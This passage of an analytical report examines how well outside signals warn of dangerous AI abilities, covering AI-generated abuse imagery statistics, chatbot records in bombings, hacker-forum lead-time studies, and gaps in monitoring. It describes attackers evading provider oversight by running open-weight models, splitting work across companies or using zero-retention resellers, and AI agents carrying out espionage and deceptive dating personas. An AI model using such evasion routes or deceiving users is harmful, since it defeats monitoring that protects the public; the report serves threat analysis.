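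The counts probably leave out more AI-generated images as the models improve. In 2023, analysts could often spot these images by their extra fingers or odd lighting. They now see almost no such errors, and they record an image as AI-generated only if its source or the file's metadata shows it. A perfect fake without either clue would be counted as a photograph. The opposite mistake is also possible. One offender claimed that real images were AI-generated, and police disproved the claim by checking the images against a national database.

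### Why this came closer to a tripwire than hacking did

A tripwire needs a sign that observers can recognise. An AI-generated abuse image largely provides one, because the image itself is evidence of what the model can do. If analysts find a realistic one on a forum and know that AI made it, they know that somebody has used a capable model. An exploit is much weaker evidence of how it was made. In the zero-day case, Google's investigators had to infer a model's involvement from comments and a made-up severity score.

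Before AI could generate abuse imagery, the law already distinguished images that look like photographs from those that do not, and the IWF's analysts had long experience of applying that standard. Threat intelligence companies have no comparable standard for deciding when AI has contributed enough to an attack for it to count as AI-enabled.

The hotline could also see activity that AI companies could not, because offenders preferred open-weight models, which left no provider logs to search. Some forums even ban members who try to make abuse images with models hosted by a company, because the company could identify them. The IWF cannot see into encrypted chats or private computers, but it could still recognise the new ability from the material that offenders shared openly.

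The IWF could publish its findings and recommend action, but no company or government had promised beforehand to respond when realistic images appeared.

### The CyberTipline's false alarm

American hotline figures show how a tripwire based on report counts could go wrong. NCMEC recorded 4,700 CyberTipline reports connected to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. In September 2025, it published half-year figures to get the information out quickly. *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call* (2025) reported a rise from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. By March 2026, the total for 2025 had reached 1.5 million.

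About 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon, which had scanned public web data for abuse imagery before training its models on the data and reported every possible match. The reports did not concern AI-generated images. After people checked the 1,098,047 matches, Amazon confirmed 4,376 as abuse imagery and retracted the other 99.6% as false positives.

NCMEC's form grouped these reports with cases of people using AI for abuse because both were connected to AI. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes how news coverage then presented the total as a flood of AI-generated imagery. The early half-year figure must also have included many of Amazon's reports, since it exceeds the roughly 400,000 reports that remain for all of 2025 without Amazon's.

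By August 2026, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* web page had replaced the 1.5 million with "more than 400,000" and divided the reports by type:

| What the report concerns | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompt included in the report | Over 145,000 |
| Trying to make abuse imagery from an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Abuse imagery that companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
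| Making or possessing AI-generated abuse imagery | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| A connection to AI, but too little information to say what | Over 200,000 |

Half of the remaining reports are still too vague to interpret, and fewer than 2% clearly involve someone making or possessing AI-generated abuse imagery. Even so, NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-generated imagery in 2024 and 2025.

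NCMEC's trained staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. Companies flagged only about 11,000, although the reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023. A count of files that staff had checked would be a much better indicator than the number of reports, but checking takes time, and NCMEC labelled more than 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025.

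### What the warning changed

AI-generated abuse images were already illegal in Britain when the IWF warned about them, but guides to making them and models that offenders had trained to produce them were not. MPs proposed amendments to close these gaps, but none had become law by July 2024, and several had lapsed because of the general election. In February 2025, the government announced a new offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate abuse images. The bill containing this offence was still before the House of Lords in March 2026, 32 months after the first public warning.

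The IWF's 2026 report counts 45 American states with laws that explicitly cover AI-generated or computer-edited abuse imagery. The United States had no federal law specifically against the tools used to make it, and the European Union was still negotiating common rules. The link between the IWF's warning and legislation is clearest in Britain, where the government took up measures that the charity had requested. Lawmakers in other countries were also responding to scandals at home. South Korea, for example, criminalised possessing and viewing sexual deepfakes after a wave of cases in its schools and universities in 2024.

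In February 2025, Europol supported an operation across 19 countries against a group that distributed fully AI-generated abuse imagery. Police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 people, but Europol said that the lack of national laws on such imagery had made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

Companies acted sooner, though mostly through voluntary commitments. By July 2024, major AI developers had signed principles to prevent the use of their products for child abuse, and Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, had joined the IWF. The British government later moved to let bodies such as the IWF test whether models can generate child abuse images, because such testing could otherwise be illegal.

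The warning influenced law and company practice, but these changes could not remove the copies of models that offenders had already downloaded. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 specialised models on a single dark-web forum, some of which could reproduce the likeness of known victims.

### Chat records recovered after violence

Police sometimes obtain a suspect's conversations with a chatbot, which can show exactly what help the person sought. On January 1, 2025, a US Army Special Forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the local sheriff said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had provided only publicly available information and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

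In May 2025, a man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. Federal prosecutors said that records from an AI chat application showed he had researched how to make explosives. They also alleged that another man had shipped him large amounts of a chemical used to make explosives.

These records are strong evidence that a suspect had access to a model and used it. They can also show what the suspect intended, when planning began and whether the model refused. Investigators can compare the model's answers with the suspect's device, purchases and other searches to see whether the suspect followed the advice.

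Uplift is harder to establish. The Las Vegas bomber had military training, and the Palm Springs bomber allegedly had a human supplier. Either might have found the same information through an ordinary search. More convincing evidence would be a record of someone repeatedly failing at a step, getting help that was hard to find elsewhere, and then succeeding. Even that would not rule out untraced help from another person or a website.

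The records that reach the public are also a poor sample. Police usually look for them after an attack or arrest, when the case is serious enough to justify a search, and may keep them secret until a trial. People who delete their conversations or run a model on their own computer may leave nothing to find. A few cases can therefore show that violent people consult chatbots, but not how many do so or whether this has made attacks more likely.

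## How much warning the signals give

Police usually find a suspect's chat records only after an attack. Other signals may appear before most of the harm occurs. Their value depends on lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the harm it warns of. A trace in a log doesn't count as a usable warning until someone has read it.

### From ability to publication

A dangerous ability typically goes through six stages before outsiders learn that criminals are using it.

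| Stage | What happens | What can delay the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ability shown in a lab | A test reveals that a model can do something dangerous | The developer holds the model back or adds safeguards |
| Public access | Anyone can pay to use the model or download it | Criminals have to learn what it can do and have a reason to change their methods |
| First misuse | A criminal uses the ability | The criminal may work in private or hide the evidence |
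| First trace | A log, file, forum post or complaint records the misuse | Nobody may be looking for it |
| Detection | Somebody recognises what the trace means | Investigators need to confirm the case, and may want to keep it secret |
| Publication | Other companies and governments learn of it | They still have to decide what to do |

Suppose a lab's tests show in January that a model can write a certain kind of exploit. The lab releases the model in March, a criminal first uses the ability in April, and the lab notices in June and publishes a report in August. If large-scale attacks begin in November, other companies have had three months to prepare. But the lab's report came five months too late to serve as a check on its tests, because the lab had to decide by March how tightly to guard the model.

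Lead time also depends on who needs the warning. In this example, the lab can ban accounts and improve its classifiers from June, while everyone else has to wait until August.

The stages can come in a different order. If a lab's tests miss an ability, criminals may be the first to demonstrate it. In that case, even a late warning is valuable.

Warnings about Mirai, a malicious program that took over internet-connected cameras and home routers, came weeks before a large attack but after the program already existed. On October 21, 2016, attackers used Mirai to overwhelm Dyn, a company that helps direct web traffic, and hundreds of websites became unreachable. *Early Warnings of Cyber Threats in Online Discussions* (Sapienza, Shakarian and colleagues, 2018) describes an automatic system that issued its first warnings about Mirai on September 5. The paper gives the lead time as 49 days, but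 its own dates are 46 days apart.

Those first warnings came from security researchers sharing a blog post on Twitter, not from criminals. The system found the name on dark-web forums only on October 1, the day after somebody released Mirai's source code on one of them. That was still 20 days before the attack on Dyn. But both warnings came after attackers had a working program, since even the researchers on Twitter were discussing one that already existed.

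### Twenty years of forum posts and security reports

*You Might Have Known It Earlier* (Paladini, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of how early hacker forums give warning. It compared about 88 million posts from 34 English-language forums with 75,433 articles and reports from 16 public sources, including security companies and news sites. Most of the posts came from CrimeBB, the Cambridge collection. Both sets covered January 2002 to April 2023.

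The researchers first trained a language model to discard posts about games, sport and other irrelevant subjects, which left nearly two million. A second model, DarkBERT, then picked out security terms, such as the names of malware and attackers. They tested it on text that people had labelled by hand, using the F1 score, which combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. DarkBERT scored about 82% on forum posts and 86% on reports. Finally, they searched for each term in both collections and calculated its latency:

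latency = date of first security report − date of first forum post

A positive latency means the term appeared on a forum first. If forum members began discussing a program in March 2014 and the first report came out in March 2017, the program's latency is about 1,096 days.

Forums came first for 64.69% of the terms. The share was almost the same, at 62.77%, among the 1,554 terms that matched a hand-made list of known malware and attackers. The first dates in the two places were within 30 days of each other for only 3.95% of terms.

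Forum discussion of a hacking tool can begin before, after or at the same time as coverage in security reports. Agent Tesla, which gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer, appeared on forums in 2014, about three years before security reports mentioned it. Reports covered Angler, a kit for infecting people's computers with malware, from early 2014, but forum members didn't begin mentioning it until 2015. EternalBlue, an exploit developed by the US National Security Agency, became public when hackers leaked it in April 2017, and discussion began immediately both on forums and in security reports. Paladini and colleagues found no sign on the forums of the flaw it used before the leak.

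The overall share combines years with very different results. The researchers grouped the known names by the year each first appeared on a forum. Until 2012, the median latency for each year was between 1,465 and 3,189 days, or roughly four to nine years. It then fell steadily and became negative in 2016, meaning that reports usually came first. The average latency was clearly positive before 2015 and clearly negative after 2016. It was 167 days in 2015 and −160 days in 2016, but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

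Paladini and colleagues suggest that forums became less useful because the authorities were watching them, members were moving to services such as Telegram, and security companies had become better at finding threats. All three explanations are plausible, but the study's design could also have produced much of the decline.

### How the study's dates limit the result

The data's fixed start and end dates are a problem because they limit how long a lead can be. A program that first appeared on a forum in 2004 had almost 19 years to turn up in a security report, while one that first appeared in 2020 had less than three. For each year later that a program first appeared on a forum, the longest possible forum lead is a year shorter and the longest possible lead for reports is longer.

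The last column of the table shows how strong this effect could be. It gives the median latency that would result if forum discussions and reports were unrelated and the first report were equally likely to appear on any date in the study.

| First forum post on July 1 of | Longest possible forum lead | Longest possible report lead | Median latency if the dates were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 18.8 years | 2.5 years | +8.2 years |
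| 2008 | 14.8 years | 6.5 years | +4.2 years |
| 2012 | 10.8 years | 10.5 years | +0.2 years |
| 2016 | 6.8 years | 14.5 years | −3.8 years |
| 2020 | 2.8 years | 18.5 years | −7.8 years |

Even if the dates were unrelated, forums would seem to provide years of warning at first and none later. The real medians were still about four years or more around 2012, when unrelated dates would give almost zero, so forums probably did have some real lead. But the fixed dates would make the median fall anyway, so the fall is weak evidence that forums became less useful. Paladini and colleagues do not list this effect among the study's limits.

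The end date also excludes slow cases. If a new Agent Tesla had appeared on a forum in 2022 and taken three years to reach a security report, the study could not have matched it. A fairer comparison would give each term the same amount of time, for example by counting only reports published within two years before or after the first forum post and leaving out the first and last two years of data.

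The large number of forum posts may also exaggerate how often forums came first. The study had more than 1,100 posts for every report, so a term in general use had many more chances to turn up early on a forum. Some malware names are also ordinary words. A 2003 post about an "angler", for example, is probably about fishing. DarkBERT takes context into account but still makes mistakes.

A more basic problem for early warning is that researchers chose the terms with hindsight. Someone advertised a remote-control program called XRAT on a forum in 2011, five years before Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware, began tracking it. The advertisement described an amazing tool that was "not a virus", and an analyst at the time had no obvious reason to single it out. The researchers extracted more than 55,000 terms from the forums, of which only 1,554 were on the list of known threats. An analyst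 who investigated every new term would have looked at about 35 for each one on the list, although some of the others may also have been real threats.

The study is therefore good evidence that some malware circulates openly for years before security companies write about it. It provides little evidence about how much warning forums give now, especially about AI, because its data end five months after ChatGPT came out.

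### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

Researchers can avoid hindsight bias by having a program make predictions using only the information available at the time, then checking them against what happened. Most such studies try to predict which software flaws attackers will exploit, because companies cannot fix every flaw immediately.

Almukaynizi (2019), in *Proactive Identification of Cybersecurity Threats Using Online Sources*, examined 12,598 flaws that became public in 2015 and 2016. According to the security company Symantec's records of attacks, attackers exploited about 2.4% of all these flaws and 13.8% of the 378 mentioned on dark-web and similar sites. The mentioned flaws were almost six times as likely to be exploited as flaws overall, but about 86% of them had no recorded attack. Tavabi, Goyal and colleagues, in *DarkEmbed*, found an even lower share in a larger collection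 covering 2010 to 2017, where 149 of the 1,886 flaws mentioned, or 8%, had known exploits.

Almukaynizi then trained a program on the earliest 70% of the flaws and tested it on the rest. The program used the flaws' official descriptions and severity scores, published demonstrations of exploits, and dark-web posts. About 45% of the flaws it flagged were later exploited, but it flagged only 35% of all the flaws that were exploited. It still did much better than severity scores alone, which flagged far too many flaws.

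Almukaynizi tested the program with and without the dark-web posts on 32 exploited flaws that had been mentioned on the dark web. It found 12 of them either way, but adding the posts raised its precision, the share of flagged flaws that attackers really exploited, from 23% to 67%. This implies that the posts cut false alarms from about 40 to six.

That is a large improvement, but the sample was small and the test mixed earlier and later flaws at random, so the program could learn from events that came after the ones it was predicting. Almukaynizi mixed them because the chronological test contained only four relevant dark-web cases, too few to measure anything.

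Dark web mentions of exploited flaws gave at most about three months' warning of the first recorded attack, and many gave none. Just over 60% of the flaws were first mentioned within 100 days of that attack, some before it and some after. The rest were first mentioned later, up to 18 months after the attack.

Prediction studies can also look better than they are if they include easy cases. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017) found that 59.3% of flaws with a published exploit already had one by the time they entered the official US database. Looking up existing exploits would have caught all of these without a false alarm. When the researchers removed these cases, the share of exploited flaws that their program found fell from about 33% to roughly 10% at best.

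A test of daily predictions had a worse result. *Mining user interaction patterns in the darkweb to predict enterprise cyber incidents* (2019) used unusual activity on dark-web forums to predict malicious-email attacks over the following two weeks. In one 20-day period, a company had attacks on five days, and the program predicted three of them. Its precision was 26%, so it predicted attacks on 11 or 12 of the 20 days. Picking that many days at random would also get about three right on average. The test therefore provides no evidence that the method works, though it was too short to show that it never does.

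Sapienza and colleagues' system looked more accurate. It issued 661 warnings in five months, and most of the five experts who checked them considered about 84% relevant to current or imminent threats. But "current" threats include attacks that have already happened, and the experts could search for later news before deciding. For example, the system warned about a data breach at BrazzersForum the day after newspapers reported it. So the 84% shows that the warnings were rarely about irrelevant subjects, but it doesn't show that they came in time. The researchers did not calculate an average lead time.

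They also didn't show whether anyone could have told which warnings were important. The system produced more than four a day. Mirai eventually stood out, with 94 warnings, but many of these came after its source code was public and the story had spread.

### Surges in scanning before a flaw becomes public

Attackers often scan the internet for vulnerable devices, and companies can record this activity even if no one discusses it. GreyNoise's *Ten Days Before Zero* compares surges in such traffic with the dates manufacturers disclosed 33 flaws in their products. After nearly two-thirds of the surges, the manufacturer of the targeted products disclosed a flaw within six weeks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An earlier GreyNoise study put the share at 80%, but found the pattern only in products from eight manufacturers.

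In the cases with the longest warnings, activity rose 39 days before Cisco disclosed a flaw with the highest possible severity score, 36 days before the disclosure of a serious VMware flaw, and 24 days before the disclosure of one in MikroTik's products. A Fortinet flaw came with only one day's warning. The amount of traffic was the useful signal, while the number of internet addresses involved did not give early warning by itself.

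These intervals measure the time before disclosure, not before harm. Cybersecurity Dive describes the early activity in the Cisco, VMware and MikroTik cases as exploitation, so some victims may have had no warning. The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how often a disclosure follows a week of normal traffic. If a large manufacturer discloses a new flaw every month, one will follow within six weeks of any date, whether or not traffic has risen.

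This kind of signal could show that attackers have found a flaw before the software's maker knows about it, but not whether an AI model helped them. Analysts would need other evidence to connect a surge to a capability threshold.

### Three AI cases

No equivalent study exists for AI, but the public record is enough to roughly date three cases described earlier: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the zero-day exploit that Google found, and AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse.

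| | Autonomous espionage | Zero-day developed with AI | Realistic abuse video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier sign | August 2025: Anthropic reports an extortionist who used Claude Code to carry out attacks | April 2026: Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability | March–April 2024: IWF analysts find nine crude videos on one forum, which they report in July |
| First known misuse | By mid-September 2025 | By May 2026 | Between mid-2024 and 2025 |
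| Detection | Mid-September 2025 | By May 2026 | During 2025 |
| Publication | November 13, 2025 | May 2026 | By March 2026 |
| Known harm by publication | A handful of successful intrusions | None, and Google may have prevented it | 3,443 AI-generated videos recorded in 2025 |
| What followed | By September 2026, Anthropic reports similar methods among every class of attacker it investigated | September 2026: OpenAI rates Astra as Critical | The IWF finds more AI-generated abuse images in half of 2026 than in all of 2025 |

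The organisations that GTG-1002 broke into had no public warning of the campaign. Anthropic's announcement could help only later victims, who may have had little time to prepare. Anthropic's next collection of cases covers accounts that it began disrupting in December 2025, within weeks of the announcement, and some of the attackers using them may already have been active in November.

Anthropic's August 2025 report on the extortionist was arguably the better warning, because it came a few weeks before Anthropic detected the espionage. But it also came after serious harm, in this case to the extortionist's victims.

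The zero-day is the only one of the three cases where the warning may have come before any harm. That warning came three to four months before OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The exploit fell well short of that threshold, so the timing does not show that Google's discovery predicted Astra's rating. Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview had come a month earlier and was a clearer sign of what the best models could do.

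Google's discovery suggests that useful help with zero-days was already available outside Anthropic's restricted programme, because the public could not use Mythos Preview and the criminals had presumably used another model. Without that model's name, it is impossible to tell whether they used it within days of its release or a year later. That delay is the most useful fact for estimating how quickly the next ability might spread.

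Abuse video had the longest lead time, because analysts saw an earlier, less capable version of the same ability. The crude videos that the IWF described in July 2024 suggested that offenders were trying to make realistic ones and would probably succeed with better models. That warning came about six months before the start of 2025, the year of the large increase. When 2025 began, Britain had not yet announced its planned offence for AI tools designed to make such material.

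Waiting for the first realistic video would have given a more certain warning but less time to respond. Cybersecurity analysts face the same choice. They could treat failed attempts to find zero-days with a model as an early sign, but this would produce more false warnings than waiting for a success. In Unit 42's exposed logs, for example, an AI agent researched many targets but could not break in.

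The three cases probably make detection look faster than it usually is. The table includes only misuse that somebody recognised and published, so it leaves out cases that nobody has noticed, however long they have been going on.

Harm statistics, such as the FBI's annual figures, appear even later, so they are more useful for checking an earlier warning than for giving one.

### How long before open-weight models catch up

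Blocking accounts or adding safeguards in response to a warning achieves much less once an open-weight model has the same ability. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough estimate of how long these responses remain effective.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap with a general index of AI performance. For each open-weight model, he took the date on which its files became public and looked for the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for download on November 4, 2026. It scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Other major releases since 2024 had taken longer:

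| Open-weight model | Days behind the closed models at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Raschka also gives a gap of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3. This figure is the age of the best level of performance that anyone could download, so it rises every day until a better open-weight model comes out. It had grown from 64 days at the model's release because Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model 29 days later. For early warning, the 64 days matter more, because they show how long Fable 5.1's level of performance was available only from companies that could control its use.

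Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own general index. AISI compared cyber performance, which is more relevant here, and found a gap of four to seven months. Estimates may differ partly because some tests use public questions and others use private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make it seem more capable than it is.

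A general index may also be a poor guide to a particular danger. A model could match Fable 5.1 overall because it is better at mathematics but still be worse at finding software flaws. Two to seven months is a reasonable range for planning, but it could be wrong for any single ability.

The range is measured from the public release of a closed model. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Labs could therefore have more time to prepare than outsiders, if they recognise the ability when they test it.

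The useful warning period may be shorter than the gap in test scores suggests. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that attackers can compensate for a weaker open-weight model by running it for longer or building better software around it. They only need a model that is good enough for the attack they have in mind, even if it is weaker than the best closed one.

This leaves little room for the delays in the three AI cases. Anthropic took about two months to publish the GTG-1002 case after detecting it. If criminals misused a new closed model on the day of its release, and the developer noticed immediately but also took two months to publish, governments and other companies would have about five months' warning before an open-weight equivalent appeared, assuming a seven-month gap. With a 64-day gap, they would have almost none. Any delay before the first misuse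 or its detection would shorten the warning further.

Open-weight models can also shorten the last stage, between a public warning and an attack. A published fix shows where the flaw was, and users remain exposed until they receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test on the Firefox web browser, whose developers sometimes publish fixes before sending them to users. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim. Defenders who learn of a flaw from its published fix may therefore have to respond before the update has reached anyone.

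## What the signals miss

Analysts can measure lead time only for misuse that somebody has noticed. Other misuse stays hidden for several reasons, which determine whether another source can reveal it.

### Attackers who do not advertise

People post on criminal forums to get something from strangers, such as customers, advice or admiration. State espionage groups can do without these, and *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes that sophisticated attackers rarely share information or tools on the forums. Hughes and colleagues add that new kinds of flaws and exploits hardly ever originate in the cybercrime underground, which lacks the money, skills and organisation for research. Open forums are therefore better for tracking the spread of a dangerous ability than for detecting its first use.

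AI companies' logs fill part of this gap. They gave Anthropic a detailed view of the Russian espionage group that was behind the hotel Wi-Fi attacks and also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. But the logs helped only because the group used an American company's hosted model. A state with capable models of its own could use those instead and leave no such logs.

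Victims' records can also reveal attacks of this kind, but they have become harder to interpret. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-resourced group. According to Anthropic, that inference is no longer reliable, because lone attackers with AI can run campaigns that needed many skilled people a year earlier. The same traces could come from a large team that barely used AI or from one person who depended on it, and only the second case would be evidence of substantial uplift.

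### Moves to private channels

Criminals who do talk to each other may stop doing so in public. Flashpoint reports that in the first half of 2026 they increasingly ran AI tools on their own machines, so they had less need to ask developers for help or buy access on forums. The company calls this a "visibility gap" for defenders. Flashpoint sells intelligence from hard-to-reach criminal channels, so it benefits if customers believe in the gap. It also counted a large number of AI posts in the same six months, but the gap could still exist if beginners and spammers were filling the public channels while more capable people left.

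Hughes and colleagues accept that some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube, but point out that the forums remain large, active markets.

Threat intelligence companies can recover some of the lost discussion by getting into closed channels. Attack traces and seized devices do not depend on where criminals talk, but they usually become available only after an attack. Price data would be harder to replace. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for images made by getting around a model's safeguards, since the price could show how well the safeguards work. Researchers can track these prices only while sellers advertise openly.

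### Models that attackers run themselves

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model leaves no provider logs. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will abandon hosted models if open-weight ones become about as cost-effective, if safeguards on hosted models become too restrictive, or if most attacks turn out not to need the best models. Stricter safeguards make hosted models less useful to criminals, but can also drive criminals to models that nobody monitors.

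The safeguards may still be worthwhile if the criminal's alternative is much weaker, because the criminal then becomes less dangerous as well as harder to see. Open-weight models are only about two to seven months behind, so this benefit may not last long.

Other sources can partly make up for the missing logs, though none shows what people privately ask a model to do. Once an open-weight model's files are public, outsiders can test its abilities without the developer's permission. Decoy servers may identify the model behind an attack, and hotlines can find abuse imagery regardless of which model made it.

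Distillation campaigns visible in the logs may also give an earlier sign. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the new model. A distillation campaign that seems to be about coding could therefore come shortly before an open-weight model that helps with attacks. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which is easy to notice. But analysts cannot tell from the logs how capable the new model will be, or whether its developer will release the weights.

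### Work split between companies

An attacker who uses several companies' models shows each company only part of the work. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese studio was running more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as real people. Over two weeks, Claude played more than 4,700 personas and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. Another company's model suggested replies for paid workers, who handled video calls and other tasks that made the apps seem genuine. An image model produced the profile pictures.

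The instructions Claude received looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation showed how the studio made money from the deception. User complaints would do little to expose it, because the users believed they were talking to people. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies, which might otherwise have seen only someone generating portraits or short replies.

Resellers can hide many people behind one account. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Others reached Claude through services with zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep the content of requests, so investigators cannot search it later.

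Some users may not know which model they are using. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic over ten days, mostly to Claude Opus models, and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi models. A forum member who praised Kimi during those ten days might have been praising Claude. Analysts who relied on such posts would then have misjudged what both models can do.

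### Models that outsiders cannot use

Criminals cannot misuse a model that only its developer can run, so forum posts, victim reports and police records will contain no evidence of misuse. The same applies if a company releases a model but withholds its dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release Astra broadly but initially limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Evidence of crime could not have confirmed or contradicted Astra's Critical rating before that release.

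Cryptography is an example of labs finding a dangerous ability first. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, while testing models it had not released. The flaws come from the mathematics behind these methods, so they were there from the start. The companies reported them to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They say the public faces no immediate threat and that newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Both now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

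Evidence from the criminal underground would probably not have given this warning. Another group might have found similar weaknesses, but would have had good reason to keep them secret. Someone who records encrypted messages and decodes them elsewhere may also leave no trace on the victim's computer. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others with comparable models could too.

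The best public hint also came from a lab. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, but together they showed, more than four months before the joint announcement, that a model could contribute to serious code-breaking research.

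Outsiders cannot verify much of the December announcement because the companies are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Without those details, the public cannot work out how much warning the government received or how easily another model could find the same weaknesses.

### Why forum studies and labs disagree

The blind spots help explain an apparent conflict in the evidence. Studies by Dupont et al. and Hughes et al. found little disruption on forums in 2025 and early 2026, while Anthropic described AI agents doing most of the work in real attacks. The researchers and the company may have observed different people or periods, or had different reasons to emphasise or discount AI.

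The difference in who was covered explains a lot. Hughes and colleagues deliberately excluded states and serious organised crime, so they would not have expected to find a state-sponsored group like GTG-1002. This is a weaker explanation for the lone activist and the extortionists whom Anthropic reported in 2026.

One of the suspected extortionists, a French speaker, sold stolen payment card records through a Telegram shop, a type of trade that underground monitoring covers. The operator had also downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys left in the code. Anthropic could see that the operator used AI to develop the shop, but a customer would have seen only stolen cards for sale. A forum study could therefore include the same criminals as a lab's report and still miss their use of AI.

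Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts also looks more like the forum studies than Anthropic's most famous cases do. Most of the accounts' users wanted help preparing attacks.

Timing explains the findings of Dupont and colleagues better than those of Hughes and colleagues. Dupont's data end in July 2025, before Anthropic detected GTG-1002, and *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* says the findings are probably outdated. The extended data of Hughes and colleagues cover most of the period in Anthropic's latest report. The researchers found some discussion of AI agents in 2026, but mainly for routine administration and running bots. The update added about 77,000 threads, but they read only 575 for it, so they could easily have missed a rare and important method.

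Incentives probably distort claims about AI in both directions. AI companies have commercial motives, and Hughes and colleagues argue that security companies also have clear reasons to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. Forum members who take pride in their technical skill have a reason to belittle AI. The researchers may have leanings of their own, since their paper criticises exaggerated claims about AI from the start and sums up its main recommendation as "don't panic".

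Anthropic described Claude's help in one of its biological cases as primarily clerical, whereas it would probably have stressed Claude's contribution if exaggeration explained most of the conflict. Microsoft reported the hotel Wi-Fi attacks before Anthropic did, so the evidence for at least that campaign does not depend on Anthropic alone.

The most convincing explanation is that the forum studies mostly observed ordinary cybercriminals, while Anthropic selected its most striking cases. The findings also conflict less than they seem to, because a few dozen attacks run largely by AI could cause serious harm without changing how thousands of small-time fraudsters make a living. Anthropic's cases are more relevant to capability thresholds, which concern what a model makes possible, while forums better show whether a method has become common.

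AI companies could test this explanation by checking how many people behind banned accounts also use criminal forums. If many of the people running autonomous attacks were active on these forums but never mentioned AI there, secrecy would explain more of the conflict than a difference in population would.

### Coverage by type of threshold

Most of the evidence comes from cybercrime because attacks are frequent and leave many traces. The table gives a rough judgment of how well outside evidence covers cybercrime and other dangers.

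| Type of threshold | Most useful outside evidence | Main blind spot | Value as a second alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Provider logs, attack traces and decoys, with forums showing how far methods spread | Skilled groups that run their own models, and unreleased models | Fairly good for released models, though often late |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Provider logs that show suspicious research | Few actors, no open market and research with legitimate uses | Poor, and unsafe to wait for |
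| Fraud and persuasion | Complaints, provider logs and advertisements for tools | People who do not realise that AI, or anyone at all, has deceived them | Good for spotting new schemes, weak on how much AI adds |
| Automated AI research | Provider logs of rival developers using a model | Most of the work happens inside AI companies | Very poor without the companies' internal records |
| Autonomy | Reports from people and organisations affected by a model's actions | Incidents during a lab's own tests and internal work | Poor without the lab's own activity records |

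Fraud is easier to observe than persuasion because people who lose money often notice eventually, while a voter who changes their mind after talking to a bot may have nothing to report.

Criminals have little reason to automate AI research, so the underground ecosystem provides almost no evidence about it. Provider logs give a partial view. Anthropic found that Alibaba, besides copying Claude's reasoning, used Claude to help develop training environments and study new model designs. This shows that a rival found Claude useful for AI research, but not how much Claude sped up the work. If a lab began using its own model to do most of its research, the evidence would be in its internal records.

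### Biological misuse

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. The company says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

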